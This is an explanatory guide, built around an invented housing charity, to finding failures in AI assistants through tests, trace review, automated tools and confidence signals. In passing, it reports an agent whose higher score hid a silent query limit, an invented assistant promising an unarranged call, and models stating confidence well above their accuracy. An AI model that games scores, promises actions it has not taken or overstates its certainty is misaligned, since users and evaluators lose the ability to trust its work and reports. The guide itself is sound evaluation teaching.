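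The answers suggested that GPT-OSS-20B won because it explained more by default. It wrote at length, like a tutor, while GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions. The judges knew the answers were meant for a beginner, but the original task didn't mention this. Once the task asked for explanation, GPT-5.1 provided it. A charity that tests models without its usual instructions could make the same mistake and end up comparing the models' default styles.

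It's less clear that real beginners would agree. AI judges made these comparisons without any real users, and in the match in the table, two of the three judges were the competing models. Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the 24 that used original tasks. The reversals depend on personalised tasks, but only eight of the checked comparisons used these. Agreement was lower on those eight, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. Personalising a task also changed its length, context and requested style together, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

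The experiment shows that the wording of a test can change which system wins, at least when the judges are AI systems. This is a good reason to keep the tenants' emails in their original wording.

### Finding tests that nobody thought of

Several tools help people test situations they hadn't thought of, either by searching real data or by inventing new cases.

*Kaleidoscope* (Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) applies the first approach to content moderation on Reddit, where each discussion community sets its own rules. A user starts with one or two real comments of a kind that matters in her community. The tool finds comments with a similar meaning, she keeps the ones that belong, and the tool searches again from the larger set. When the new results become repetitive, she specifies how the moderation model should treat the set, such as by flagging every comment in it, and runs the test.

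Thirteen Reddit users, three of them moderators, each tried this for about an hour with comments from a community they knew. They took between 3 and 12 minutes to build a set, which held 122 comments on average. As they searched, they kept finding things they hadn't thought of. One participant collecting attacks on liberals noticed the abbreviation "SJW" (social justice warrior) in a result and searched for that next. Another had planned a single set for racism but split it in two after seeing how much open insults differed from prejudice expressed in long arguments. She worked out her standard by looking at examples, so the charity should expect to revise its own as well.

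The results also helped participants decide where to use a model. One participant found that the model flagged 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. He doubted that it would suit a film community, where piracy is a common problem, but thought it could help in another community he moderated, where most removed comments were insults. A moderator elsewhere was pleased with a model that caught only about 63% of the comments he wanted removed, which a developer would probably consider poor, because he thought the human moderators caught fewer.

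Kaleidoscope can only find examples that are already in the data. A participant looking for friendly discussions of LGBT topics in a humour community kept getting hostile comments, because the data had hardly any friendly ones. Someone who wants to test a situation that hasn't come up yet has to make up examples of it.

*fAIlureNotes* (Moore, Liao and Subramonyam, 2023) describes a tool that helps product designers test models that recognise objects in photos, without writing code. The designer first describes a user, such as a cook who wants to learn the names of foods in Japan. The designer then picks or generates a photo this user might take and marks the objects the model should find. The tool compares these marks with the model's output and sorts the differences into missed objects, unnecessary objects and wrong labels. It also suggests harder variants. For example, if the model recognises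 a cat, the designer might try a photo of a cat at night.

Ten practitioners (eight designers and two product managers) used fAIlureNotes and, for comparison, a model's page on the Hugging Face website, which has documentation and a box for trying out images. All ten wrote down ideas for handling failures when they used fAIlureNotes. None did with the web page, although five talked about failure patterns there. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the researchers had walked participants through fAIlureNotes in detail, and because only fAIlureNotes has a board for grouping failures and writing notes. The study is therefore better evidence that people need somewhere to collect failures than that fAIlureNotes helped them understand the model more deeply.

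One participant had tried to work out on the web page why the model failed on a cooking pot, and wondered about reflections and lighting. The model had no label for cooking pots. Moore and colleagues' tool would have shown him this, because it checks each expected object against the model's list of labels. The model lacked labels for two thirds of the objects that participants marked. Another participant wanted to tell the tool that something it had marked as an error wasn't one, but the tool had no way to do this.

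For text, a language model can suggest the test cases. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, which extends an earlier tool so that users can ask for tests in ordinary words, for example by requesting sentences that are positive about immigration. AdaTest++ runs the tests and shows the topics covered so far as a tree, with the number of passes and failures on each branch. Users can mark a test "pass", "fail" or "not sure". Tests marked "not sure" go to a separate folder, and users can return to them once they have a clearer idea of what they expect.

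Rastogi and colleagues watched six experts on the harms of algorithms use an early version of the tool to test a model that labels text as positive or negative. The experts drew on what they already knew. One remembered that such models have trouble with negation. Another began with clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, found no failures, and moved on to slightly positive ones. A third asked the tool for sentences that are negative overall but contain positive words. The researchers turned these strategies into ready-made requests for less experienced users. Practitioners from industry then used the tool on GPT-3 and on a commercial model for labelling sentiment, and found failures on 26 topics. Both models are now old, but the strategies apply equally well to newer ones. For example, an adviser could ask for enquiries that mention a deadline only in passing.

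### Automated search

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the whole search for a model's failures to software. The software starts with a few questions from a benchmark or the user, and a language model writes new ones based on them. Some cover a different topic, and others change a detail in a question the tested model has already got wrong. The software uses web searches and small programs to work out the right answer, and an AI judge compares the tested model's answer with it.

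Since every question costs money, the software has to choose between following up known failures and looking elsewhere. It gives each line of questioning a score and continues with the highest:

score = share of failures so far + β × √(ln(all questions so far) / questions on this line)

The first part is larger for lines that have produced more failures. The second part is larger for lines the software has hardly tried, and β sets how much weight the second part gets. Suppose β is 1 and the software has asked 12 questions. The model failed four of the ten about lodgers' notice periods and passed both of the two about deposits. The lodger line scores 0.40 + √(2.48/10), or about 0.90, and the deposit line scores 0 + √(2.48/2), or about 1.11, so the next question is about deposits. If the model passes two more of those, the deposit line falls to about 0.81 and the search goes back to lodgers.

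Finally, the software groups failures that involve similar questions and similar mistakes, and a language model describes each group. It bases the description on typical failures from the group and similar questions that the tested model got right, which should keep the description from being too broad. For example, "fails on notice periods" would be too broad if the assistant gets them wrong only for tenancies that began mid-month.

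Human reviewers judged about 94% of the generated questions answerable and about 94% of the reference answers correct, so a few "failures" may be the tool's own mistakes. Depending on the model tested, 32% to 51% of the failures didn't fit into any group. Each test question cost less than ten cents. Huang and colleagues restricted the search to questions whose answers software can check, so the tool could test the charity's assistant on notice periods but not on whether a letter to a frightened tenant has the right tone. They asked people to rate the questions and failure groups, but did not study whether someone like a housing adviser could use the results.

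### Do machine-made tests resemble real use?

Generated test comments can differ a lot from what people really write, and this can change the failure rate. Suresh and colleagues tested whether a moderation model flagged political comments in a humour community that bans them. When they generated comments from templates, such as a politician's name followed by an insult, the model missed 99% in one set and 86% in another. It missed 80% of real comments that contained politicians' names, and 66% of a set the researchers had built in Kaleidoscope by searching for similar meanings. They think real political comments in that community may be more aggressive than the generated ones, and so easier for the model to catch.

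Swapping one word can also hide a difference in how a model treats two groups. One participant in their study replaced "gay" with "trans" in a set of homophobic attacks and found no significant change in how the model treated them. But when the participant compared those attacks with real transphobic comments, the model was 25% less likely to flag the transphobic ones. People attack the two groups in different ways, and changing one word doesn't reproduce those differences.

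Language models write more natural text than templates do, but Rastogi and colleagues warn that generated tests are likely to lack the diversity of the real world, which is one reason they let users steer the generator. The choice of generator also affects the results. When Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with questions from two generators, it failed 31% of the questions from one and 56% from the other. Neither figure estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the method deliberately searches for failures.

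Invented tests are therefore useful for finding failures, but people need real tasks to find out how often those failures happen. If a generated enquiry about a mid-month tenancy reveals a failure, an adviser at the charity can search last year's mailbox for similar enquiries. Finding thirty would make the failure urgent. If she finds none, she can give it the lowest priority, unless a single case could lead to someone losing their home.

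### Comparing two versions

Suppose the supplier updates the assistant, and the charity runs its 40 tasks on both versions. The old version passes 32 and the new one 34, or 80% and 85%. The totals conceal that more than two tasks changed:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 28 | 4 |
| **Old version fails** | 6 | 2 |

After the update, the system passed six tasks it had failed before and failed four it had passed. The other 30 had the same result both times, so only the ten that changed can show which version is better.

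If the two versions were equally good, each of these ten would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like a coin toss. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and 386 of them have six or more heads, which makes the chance of at least six repairs about 38%. The charity would have been just as interested in a result that favoured the old version, so it doubles this figure. Two equally good versions would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about three times out of four (p ≈ 0.75). This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, and anyone can do it with a free online calculator.

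Forty tasks are too few to show whether the new version is an improvement or the two versions are equally good. With ten changed tasks, at least nine would have to change in the same direction for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even with 400 tasks and the same proportions (60 repairs and 40 new failures), p would still be about 0.057. A small charity will rarely be able to prove that a new version is five percentage points better.

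Some of the ten changes may not come from the update. Suppose the charity ran each task only once on each version, and every task has an 80% chance of passing with either version. The chance that a task passes in one round and fails in the other is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, so about 13 of the 40 results would change even if the supplier had changed nothing. Most real tasks are probably steadier than that, but it's still a good idea to rerun the changed ones several times on each version before complaining to the supplier.

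If all four new failures turn out to be real, they matter even though the overall comparison is inconclusive. The statistical test counts every task equally, but some matter more to tenants than others. The six repairs might be friendlier openings, while the four new failures might all be replies that leave out a deadline. The advisers may also have stopped checking these replies closely because the old version got them right. If all four tenants are lodgers, the charity has probably found a pattern in the failures.

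The charity can act on this without knowing which version is better on average. It can ask the supplier to keep the old version running for now, or accept the new one and have advisers write the replies to lodgers themselves. In either case it should send the supplier the four enquiries with both sets of drafts. The supplier can rerun the enquiries, which it couldn't do with a complaint that the assistant "has got worse".

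## How can a tool find failures in records of past use?

The charity's 40 test tasks can reveal failures only on similar enquiries. To find other failures, the advisers can use error analysis, in which they read some of the 400 traces the assistant produces each month and count the mistakes of each kind. Software can do some or nearly all of this work.

### Five traces read by hand

The five traces in this example, like the charity, are invented. An adviser starts by reading each trace in full and writing down in her own words whatever seems wrong.

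| Trace | What happened | Her note |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman who rents a room in her landlord's home has to leave by Friday. The search returns the leaflet for ordinary tenants. The draft gives that leaflet's notice period and doesn't mention Friday. | Wrong leaflet, so wrong notice period. Nothing about Friday. |
| 2 | A tenant asks about his deposit and mentions a court hearing on the 14th. The draft explains deposits correctly. | Good on deposits, ignores the hearing. |
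| 3 | A man asks whether "the family" can change the locks while he is away. The draft lists the rights of someone who has a home to himself. | Who is "the family"? Should have asked if he lives with the landlord. |
| 4 | A tenant asks for a phone call. The draft promises one on Tuesday, but the calendar has no entry. | Promises a call that nobody will make. |
| 5 | A tenant asks who has to repair the boiler. The draft is right. | Fine. |

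At first the notes seem to describe unrelated problems. "Wrong leaflet" and "Who is 'the family'?" don't have a word in common. When she puts them next to each other, she sees that both people probably live with their landlord, and that the assistant treated both as ordinary tenants. She ends up with three groups:

| Failure pattern | Traces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a lodger as an ordinary tenant | 1, 3 | 2 |
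| Ignores a date in the email | 1, 2 | 2 |
| Promises something it hasn't arranged | 4 | 1 |

Trace 1 appears twice because its two failures are independent. With the right leaflet, the notice period would have been correct, but the draft still wouldn't have mentioned Friday. The wrong leaflet and the wrong notice period count as one failure because the first led to the second.

The method comes from qualitative research, where people sort interviews and other texts in much the same way. *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar's guide based on their course for engineers and product managers, recommends that one person who knows the users well do the reading and have the final say. It also advises beginners to note only the first failure in each trace, since an early mistake can cause later ones.

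Reviewers should also record problems that aren't the model's fault. In one of the guide's examples, a support assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, perhaps because it has no way to look one up. The missing link is a problem for the customer whatever the cause. Husain and Shankar look for causes only after the team has decided which problems matter, so that reviewers can get through more traces and write better notes.

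They also advise against writing a detailed marking scheme before reading any traces. Reviewers who tick off a list can overlook whatever isn't on it, and their idea of a good answer changes as they read. The Reddit users who built test sets with Kaleidoscope had the same experience.

Five traces are enough to explain the method but far too few to rely on. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. For a full review, they recommend at least 100 varied traces, and more if new ones keep revealing new kinds of failure. A sample of 30 can miss uncommon failures. If a failure occurs in 2% of traces, a random sample of 30 has about a 45% chance of including at least one example (1 − 0.98³⁰). With 100 traces, the chance is about 87%.

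What the counts mean depends on how the charity picks the traces. Suppose it draws 100 at random and finds that the assistant treated a lodger as an ordinary tenant in 14 of them. The true share across all traces could plausibly be between about 9% and 22%. If the charity had picked traces that tenants complained about, it would probably have found more failures per hour of review, but the counts wouldn't show how common each kind of failure is. A deliberately varied sample has the same drawback, because it contains a larger share of unusual enquiries than an ordinary month does.

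The largest group isn't always the most urgent either. A tenant who misses a court hearing can lose his home, so the charity might fix the ignored dates before a more frequent but harmless mistake.

### How CLEAR automates the analysis

At three minutes each, an adviser would need 20 hours to read a month's 400 traces. *CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool, built by researchers at IBM, that uses language models to read them. An AI judge comments on each output, and the tool turns those comments into a short list of recurring issues, with a count for each.

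If the charity used CLEAR, the judge would first give every draft a score and a written criticism. The judge can use a reference answer but doesn't need one. For trace 1, it might write that the draft leaves out the deadline and gives the wrong notice period for someone who lives with her landlord.

A language model then shortens each criticism. It reads up to 150 of the shortened criticisms, excluding those of drafts that got full marks, and lists the recurring problems. A further request merges duplicates, so that "omits the deadline" and "fails to mention the date" become one issue. The final list has between 3 and 15 issues. The model then assigns each criticism to every issue it fits, and the software counts the matches. For 400 drafts, the shortening and matching could take about 800 requests, or fewer if many drafts get full marks, on top of the 400 for judging.

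The results appear on a dashboard. A user can click on an issue to read the drafts that have it, or filter for drafts that have one issue but not another.

In one demonstration, the researchers analysed answers to school maths problems from Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model. The judge found no issues in 78.4% of them. The most common issues were calculation errors (13.2% of answers) and misunderstanding the problem (11.8%). One answer can have several issues, so the issue percentages add up to about 47%, although only 21.6% of answers had any. A user could address the calculation errors by giving the model a calculator.

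The quality of the list depends on how the software groups the criticisms. The researchers also tried an older IBM method that groups similar sentences and largely keeps their wording. For the same maths problems, it reported "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect" as an issue in 11.2% of answers. That category is of little use because step 7 is a different calculation in each problem. GPT-4o, which summarised the criticisms in its own words, produced categories such as "Incorrect handling of units or conversions".

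The model can miss rare failures when it draws up the list. If one imperfect draft in a hundred has a certain fault and the model is given 150 randomly chosen criticisms, there is a 22% chance that none of them mentions it. Even if one does, the model might not classify a single example as a recurring problem. This matters little for the charity's 400 drafts, most of which are presumably good, but it could matter for a company with 400,000.

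CLEAR's percentages also depend heavily on what the judge looks for. In its general mode, the judge gets no criteria specific to the task. In the task-specific mode, the user provides some, but the judge can still find other problems. The general mode found issues in 48.1% of Mixtral's answers to technical support questions, the task-specific mode in 81.5%, and another configuration of the tool in 95.5%.

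So the charity shouldn't read such a figure as the share of drafts that would mislead a tenant. It could compare the figures from two months if the judge, its instructions and the list of issues stayed the same. To estimate a real failure rate, it would have to check some of the verdicts by hand and correct the count.

The two modes also found different problems. The task-specific mode reported unsupported or speculative information in 31.8% of answers, an issue missing from the general mode's list. The general mode found answers that broke off abruptly, a problem nobody had specified in advance. A team could sensibly run the general mode first and add criteria after seeing the results.

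In a third mode, the user supplies a fixed list of issues and the software only counts how often each one occurs. This would suit the charity well. After reading some traces herself, an adviser could add "treats a lodger as an ordinary tenant" to the list, then have the tool check all 400 traces for it.

#### What users thought of it

Twelve AI practitioners and researchers, including seven application developers and three business analysts, tried CLEAR and filled in a questionnaire. Three quarters of them normally inspect outputs by hand. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the tool an average of 4.25 both for saving time and for being better than their existing practice, and 3.83 for trustworthiness. About three quarters said they would act on the results or consider doing so.

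Some participants found the issues vague or couldn't tell which were most serious, and they asked for severity ratings. The lack of ratings matters because an issue like "lacks completeness and necessary details" could mean that a response left out a courtesy or a court date.

The participants looked at results on public test sets, not their own data. They could judge whether the dashboard was pleasant and the issues plausible, but they had little chance to notice that an important failure was missing. The researchers also didn't compare CLEAR's list with one an expert had made from the same outputs. The study therefore supports the claim that practitioners like this kind of summary, but it doesn't show how many failures the summary leaves out.

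A housing adviser would need help setting up CLEAR, which involves installing a Python package and writing a configuration file. She could then explore the dashboard herself.

### A report on one person's own sessions

Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes and edits software on the user's computer, has a similar feature for individual users that needs almost no setup. When the user types /insights, the program produces a report on her recent sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the report covers what she works on, where problems arose (for instance, because Claude misunderstood a request or wrote faulty code), and how she could use the program more effectively.

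One run covers up to 200 sessions that earlier runs haven't analysed. It leaves out very short sessions, sessions on other devices and conversations on the Claude website. A user who sees from the first reply that Claude has misunderstood her may close the program at once, and the report could miss that failure because the session was too short. Claude Code deletes reports after 30 days by default, so a user who wants to know whether a problem has become rarer has to keep copies.

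To report friction, a model has to infer what the user wanted in each session and whether she got it. Its evidence is the record of what she typed and what Claude did. If she interrupts Claude after ten minutes and closes the program, she may have given up in frustration, seen that the part she needed was finished, or remembered that a colleague had already done the job. The record looks the same in all three cases unless she typed something that reveals the reason.

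She could remove the doubt by ending each session with a word such as "solved" or "abandoned". Otherwise, she should look at a few of the sessions behind a reported problem before believing the report.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If Claude writes code with a hidden fault and the user thanks it and leaves, the session looks like a success. A report on friction mostly contains failures the user already noticed, though she may learn from it that an annoyance she had blamed on bad luck happens every week.

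The report also includes suggested instructions that she can add to a file Claude reads at the start of each session. SSW, a software consultancy that recommends the command, warns that these suggestions are based on what users repeat, not on whether it is good practice, so they can reinforce a bad habit as easily as a good one. For example, a programmer who keeps telling Claude to skip the tests might get a suggestion to make that instruction permanent.

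For teams, Anthropic offers smart reports, in which Claude reads a sample of transcripts from up to 28 days and groups them by type of work. A manager can add her own questions for Claude to answer from the transcripts. The reports are mainly meant to show how a team has adopted Claude and how much the team spends, so a manager who wants to know where Claude fails would have to add a question about that. Anthropic says that employers shouldn't use the reports to evaluate individuals.

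### Should software suggest the failures first?

CLEAR and /insights both give users a list of problems before they have read any traces. Whether that is a good idea became a practical question in September 2026, when Anthropic released two testing tools for Claude Code. Anthropic's *Commands* lists both under a command for developers who build products on Claude. build-eval helps a developer create tests, and hillclimb helps improve the product until it does better on them.

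Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, describes trying the tools with a colleague, Isaac Flath, in a livestream. They used conversations from an assistant that helps people rent apartments. Claude suggested several possible failures, asked them to choose one to build a test for, and recommended the one about the rules for transferring a caller to a human. Husain and Flath hadn't read the conversations yet, so they couldn't tell whether this problem was real or important. They accepted the recommendation because they thought typical users would.

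Claude then asked them to check its verdicts on individual conversations. They had to read long conversations in a text file and report any corrections in a separate chat. Later it showed them only the totals and asked, "Would you have scored any case differently?", which they couldn't answer without seeing the cases. They eventually had Claude build a web page where they could both read a conversation and correct the verdict.

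A conversation passed the resulting test only if the assistant asked the caller for confirmation exactly once, transferred the call immediately after the caller agreed, kept quiet during and after the transfer, and didn't mention its own software. If each of these four checks passes 95% of the time and they are independent, the combined pass rate is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A team that sees only the 81% doesn't know what to fix. Husain would have preferred one test per failure, or at least a separate AI judge for the first check, since ordinary code can handle the other three.

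But he was impressed by the failures Claude had found, which included problems with formatting, voice calls and handing callers to humans. He considered this the best result he had seen from a tool that looks for problems in a single pass. He still decided not to use the plugin for now. Its developer said he would update it in response to the criticism, so the plugin's faults may not last.

#### The case for automation

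Husain agrees with most of Anthropic's announcement, in which, he reports, the company stresses the importance of looking at data and choosing samples intelligently. But he complains that in his trial, the software led him to skip this step.

In its general guidance on testing, however, Anthropic recommends automatic grading where possible, and prefers many questions with slightly less reliable grades to a few that people have graded carefully. This makes sense for measuring a known failure, because small random errors matter less in a large sample.

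Reading a random sample is less effective for finding an unknown fault. Suppose 8 of the charity's 400 drafts have the same fault. A person who reads 30 random drafts has only about a 47% chance of seeing any of the eight. Software that reads all 400 will see every one, but it still has to recognise the fault. If it has no information about a notice period that changed last year, it will probably pass all eight drafts, and reading more of them won't help. An adviser who knows the new rule needs to see only one of those drafts to spot the fault.

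LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, tries to involve the user more. *Towards Automating Eval Engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a LangChain tool that reads a product's code, looks for patterns in any available traces, and proposes abilities to test. The tool interviews the user and asks her to approve each test. She can reject a bad one, but she can do so confidently only if she has seen enough traces to know what's wrong with it. Approving sensible tests also doesn't show her what the tool failed to propose.

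#### Reading some traces first

Husain and Shankar also accept a good deal of automation, but in a different order. They want a reviewer to annotate at least 30 traces without suggestions first, because an agent's early guesses can bias her judgement and make her miss failures that take knowledge of the product to recognise. The agent can then search the remaining traces for similar failures, and the reviewer accepts or rejects each suggestion. *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* describes their own tools for this, including one that builds a page for reviewing traces, picks a varied sample and groups the reviewer's notes.

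Husain therefore has a competing product, as well as a course to sell. He tried Anthropic's tools on one set of conversations and didn't count how many real problems they missed. He and Shankar describe the advice in their guide as sharp opinions that work in most cases. Their concern about bias is plausible, but neither the trial nor the guide includes an experiment comparing reviewers who saw the software's suggestions first with reviewers who didn't.

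A small organisation can act sensibly without that experiment. The adviser can read 30 traces in about an hour and a half, then run an automatic tool and compare its list of failures with hers. If the tool missed something she found, she knows one kind of failure it can't be trusted to find. She can check anything only the tool reported by opening the traces. The charity loses very little by having her read first, whereas once she has seen the tool's list, she can't read the traces without it in mind.

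### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

These lists of issues show what goes wrong and roughly how often, but not why. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that CLEAR can find frequent factual mistakes but can't identify whether they come from missing knowledge, a failed search or poor reasoning. This is a bigger problem with agents, because there can be many steps between a mistake and its visible result.

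Even a good score can hide a problem in the steps an AI system took. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* retells an account by Marius Buleandra, who works at Anthropic, of testing a newer model as a data analyst. The model seemed to beat its predecessor by nine points. Before he reported this to the company's researchers, he checked the transcripts and began to doubt the improvement. The new model regularly added a limit to its database queries, which caps the number of rows a query returns, and the score had not revealed this.

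Suppose the charity's assistant can now book appointments. A tenant writes that she received a letter on 3 March and has to reply within 14 days. The assistant takes these steps:

1. It opens the email.
2. It records the date of the letter as 13 March.
3. It notes that the tenant has 14 days to reply.
4. It calculates a deadline of 27 March.
5. It looks for a free appointment before the deadline.
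6. It books one on 24 March.
7. It sends the tenant a confirmation.

The real deadline is 17 March, so the appointment is a week late. An adviser would first notice the mistake at step 6 or 7, but everything the assistant did after step 2 was correct given the wrong date. If the charity tells the supplier that the assistant "books appointments too late", the supplier may look for a fault in the booking software.

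The *decisive step* is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. It has to be the earliest because changing the booking at step 6 would also have saved this run, but the wrong date would have stayed in the assistant's notes and could have caused another mistake later.

#### How software looks for it

The simplest tool uses an AI judge to read the whole trace and identify the step that caused the failure. This takes only one request, but the judge may choose the step where the mistake becomes visible instead of the earlier step that caused it. It may also miss details in a trace that is hundreds of pages long.

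Another tool could check the steps one by one and stop at the first mistake it finds. Each check is easier, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of good steps. If the decisive mistake comes after 20 good steps, the tool has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of stopping too early and blaming a good step.

A faster method is to check whether everything is still in order at the middle of the trace. If it is, the mistake is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The tool then repeats the check on that half, so it needs only about six checks for 64 steps. This works only if a mistake remains visible in later steps. Agents sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, so a trace can look fine in the middle even though something went wrong earlier.

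All these methods rely on a judge's opinion. A tool can also test the suspected cause by changing it. It replaces the wrong date, 13 March, with 3 March at step 2 and lets the assistant continue. Because the assistant's runs vary, the tool should repeat this several times and compare the results with runs that continue from the wrong date. If nine of ten corrected runs lead to an appointment in time, but only one of ten uncorrected runs does, the date is almost certainly the cause.

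Such a test can also show that a mistake didn't cause the failure. The assistant might have misspelled the tenant's name before it misread the date. The misspelling would be the first mistake in the trace, but correcting it wouldn't have changed the appointment. An adviser who follows the rule of noting the first failure could record the wrong one, so the rule is better suited to a quick review than to finding the cause.

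Rerunning an agent takes more resources than reading its records, and it requires a safe copy of the system. If the charity ran these twenty tests on its real mailbox and calendar, the tenant would get twenty confirmations. An outside supplier can usually set up a safe copy, but the charity probably can't. InconLens, the tool that compares several runs of the same agent, needs no reruns when a team already has successful and failed runs of the same task. However, two runs can differ at many harmless points before the difference that caused the failure.

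#### What an adviser can do herself

An adviser can often find the decisive step without any of these tools if she first writes down what should have happened. From the email alone, she writes that the letter arrived on 3 March, that the tenant has until 17 March to reply, and that the appointment must be before then. She then looks through the trace for the first place where it differs from her notes, which in this case is the date at step 2.

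Armies use a similar routine after training exercises. In an *after-action review*, the participants go over what was supposed to happen, what happened, why the two differed, and what to do next time. The order helps because a fluent trace is persuasive. Someone who starts with step 4 sees a correct calculation and may not think to check the date it was based on.

She can do this only if the trace is readable. A supplier could help by showing the assistant's main decisions in ordinary language, with the technical record underneath. The adviser must be able to open that record when a summary seems wrong. The summary should also include the dates, because one that says only "calculated the tenant's deadline" would hide the mistake she is looking for.

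When she reports the failure, she can remove the tenant's personal details from the trace, mark step 2, write the correct date next to it, and send it to the supplier. The charity can also check other traces for misread dates. If there are several, the pattern may affect deadlines and court hearings as well as appointments. The charity can then ask the assistant to quote the date from the email in every draft so that an adviser can check it quickly.

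## Can a tool warn users while they are reading an answer?

A warning next to the draft, unlike error analysis, lets the adviser correct a failure before the tenant receives the reply. Suppose a draft tells a lodger that her landlord must give her two months' notice. A tool can produce four kinds of signal about that sentence, and each kind misses certain failures:

| Signal | How the tool obtains it | A failure it can miss |
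|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | It asks the model how likely the answer is to be right | The model gives a wrong answer a high percentage |
| Disagreement | It has the model answer the question several times and compares the answers | The model makes the same mistake every time |
| Source check | It looks for a passage in the documents that supports each claim | The passage is outdated or applies to other tenants |
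| Self-report | It asks the model whether it followed its instructions | Nothing available to the model shows that it made a mistake |

### Stated confidence

The simplest signal is a percentage that the model adds to each answer to show how likely the answer is to be right. This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, including those whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret.

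The percentage helps only if it matches how often the model is right. A model is well *calibrated* if 80% of the answers it marks "80% sure" are right, 60% of those it marks "60% sure", and so on. Suppose the charity's assistant marks 50 drafts "90% sure", and the advisers find 40 of them right. Its accuracy on those drafts is 80%, 10 points below its stated confidence, so it is *overconfident*. This is unlikely to be bad luck, because an assistant that really was right 90% of the time would get 40 or fewer right in only about one in 40 such tests. If 49 of the 50 had been right, the assistant would have seemed underconfident, and the advisers might have wasted time checking good drafts.

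In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released up to mid-2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated about 81%, and the true chance was 92%.

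One test on a mixture of enquiries is therefore not enough for the charity. If the assistant does worse on lodgers' enquiries, its percentages are probably most inflated there, so the advisers should check those separately.

In February 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao complained, in an interview quoted by Conversable Economist, that AI tools do not rate their own confidence accurately. Measurements from the same year suggest that this varies a good deal by model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. It scored each answer by the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer marked 90% gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is wrong. The average is the *Brier score*, and lower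 is better. Someone who picks one of four options at random and states 25% every time would score about 0.19.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of the newest. Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same family and generation. This could matter to the charity, since a supplier may well use a small model to save money.

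#### Good calibration is not enough

An assistant that is right 80% of the time and marks every draft "80% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its percentages don't help the adviser decide which drafts to check. They can help with that only if they are lower for wrong drafts than for right ones.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, shows how much two models can differ in whether their stated confidence helps users find mistakes. Six leading models answered 41 questions about financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the documents they needed, GPT-5.6 Sol got 83% of its 123 answers right but gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5. In the same test, Claude Fable 5 gave 26 answers a confidence below 90, including 8 of its 13 mistakes. A user who double-checked only the answers below 90 would have found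 those 8 mistakes but none of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21.

These figures come from one author at a company. The program that marked the answers sometimes rejected correct ones, for example because a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the true gaps are probably smaller. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more. After a provisional correction of the marking, the share was still about 50%.

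Users often try to test an answer by challenging it, but this is less informative than it seems. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports that, in tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally stated higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones but was extremely susceptible to flat contradiction. If an adviser writes "That's wrong" and gets a different notice period, she still doesn't know which of the two is right.

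### Disagreement among repeated answers

A tool can also have the model answer the same question several times, on the theory that its answers will vary if it lacks the relevant knowledge. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), a prominent early method was SelfCheckGPT (2023), which looked for contradictions between a sentence and other outputs from the same model. *Semantic entropy*, which another group of researchers introduced the same year and developed further in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning, regardless of wording.

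*HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. The tool collects several answers and puts two of them in the same group if each follows from the other, so "28 days" and "four weeks" belong together. It then works out each group's share p of the answers and adds up the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Suppose the charity's assistant answers the lodger's question ten times. Six answers give four weeks, three give two months and one gives a week. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and about 2.30 if all ten differed. The tool shows a warning when the entropy exceeds a threshold chosen in advance.

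Comparing repeated answers works best for a single fact. Good letters to the same tenant can differ, so a tool that compared whole letters would raise false alarms. The method is also expensive, because the charity pays for ten answers instead of one, plus up to 45 comparisons between them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate semantic entropy equally well with 41% fewer answers on average.

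#### Why consistent errors escape

Now suppose the folder still contains last year's leaflet. The assistant reads it and gives the old notice period all ten times. The answers form one group with a share of 1, and since ln(1) is 0, the semantic entropy is 0. A correct answer repeated ten times would also score 0, so the tool shows no warning.

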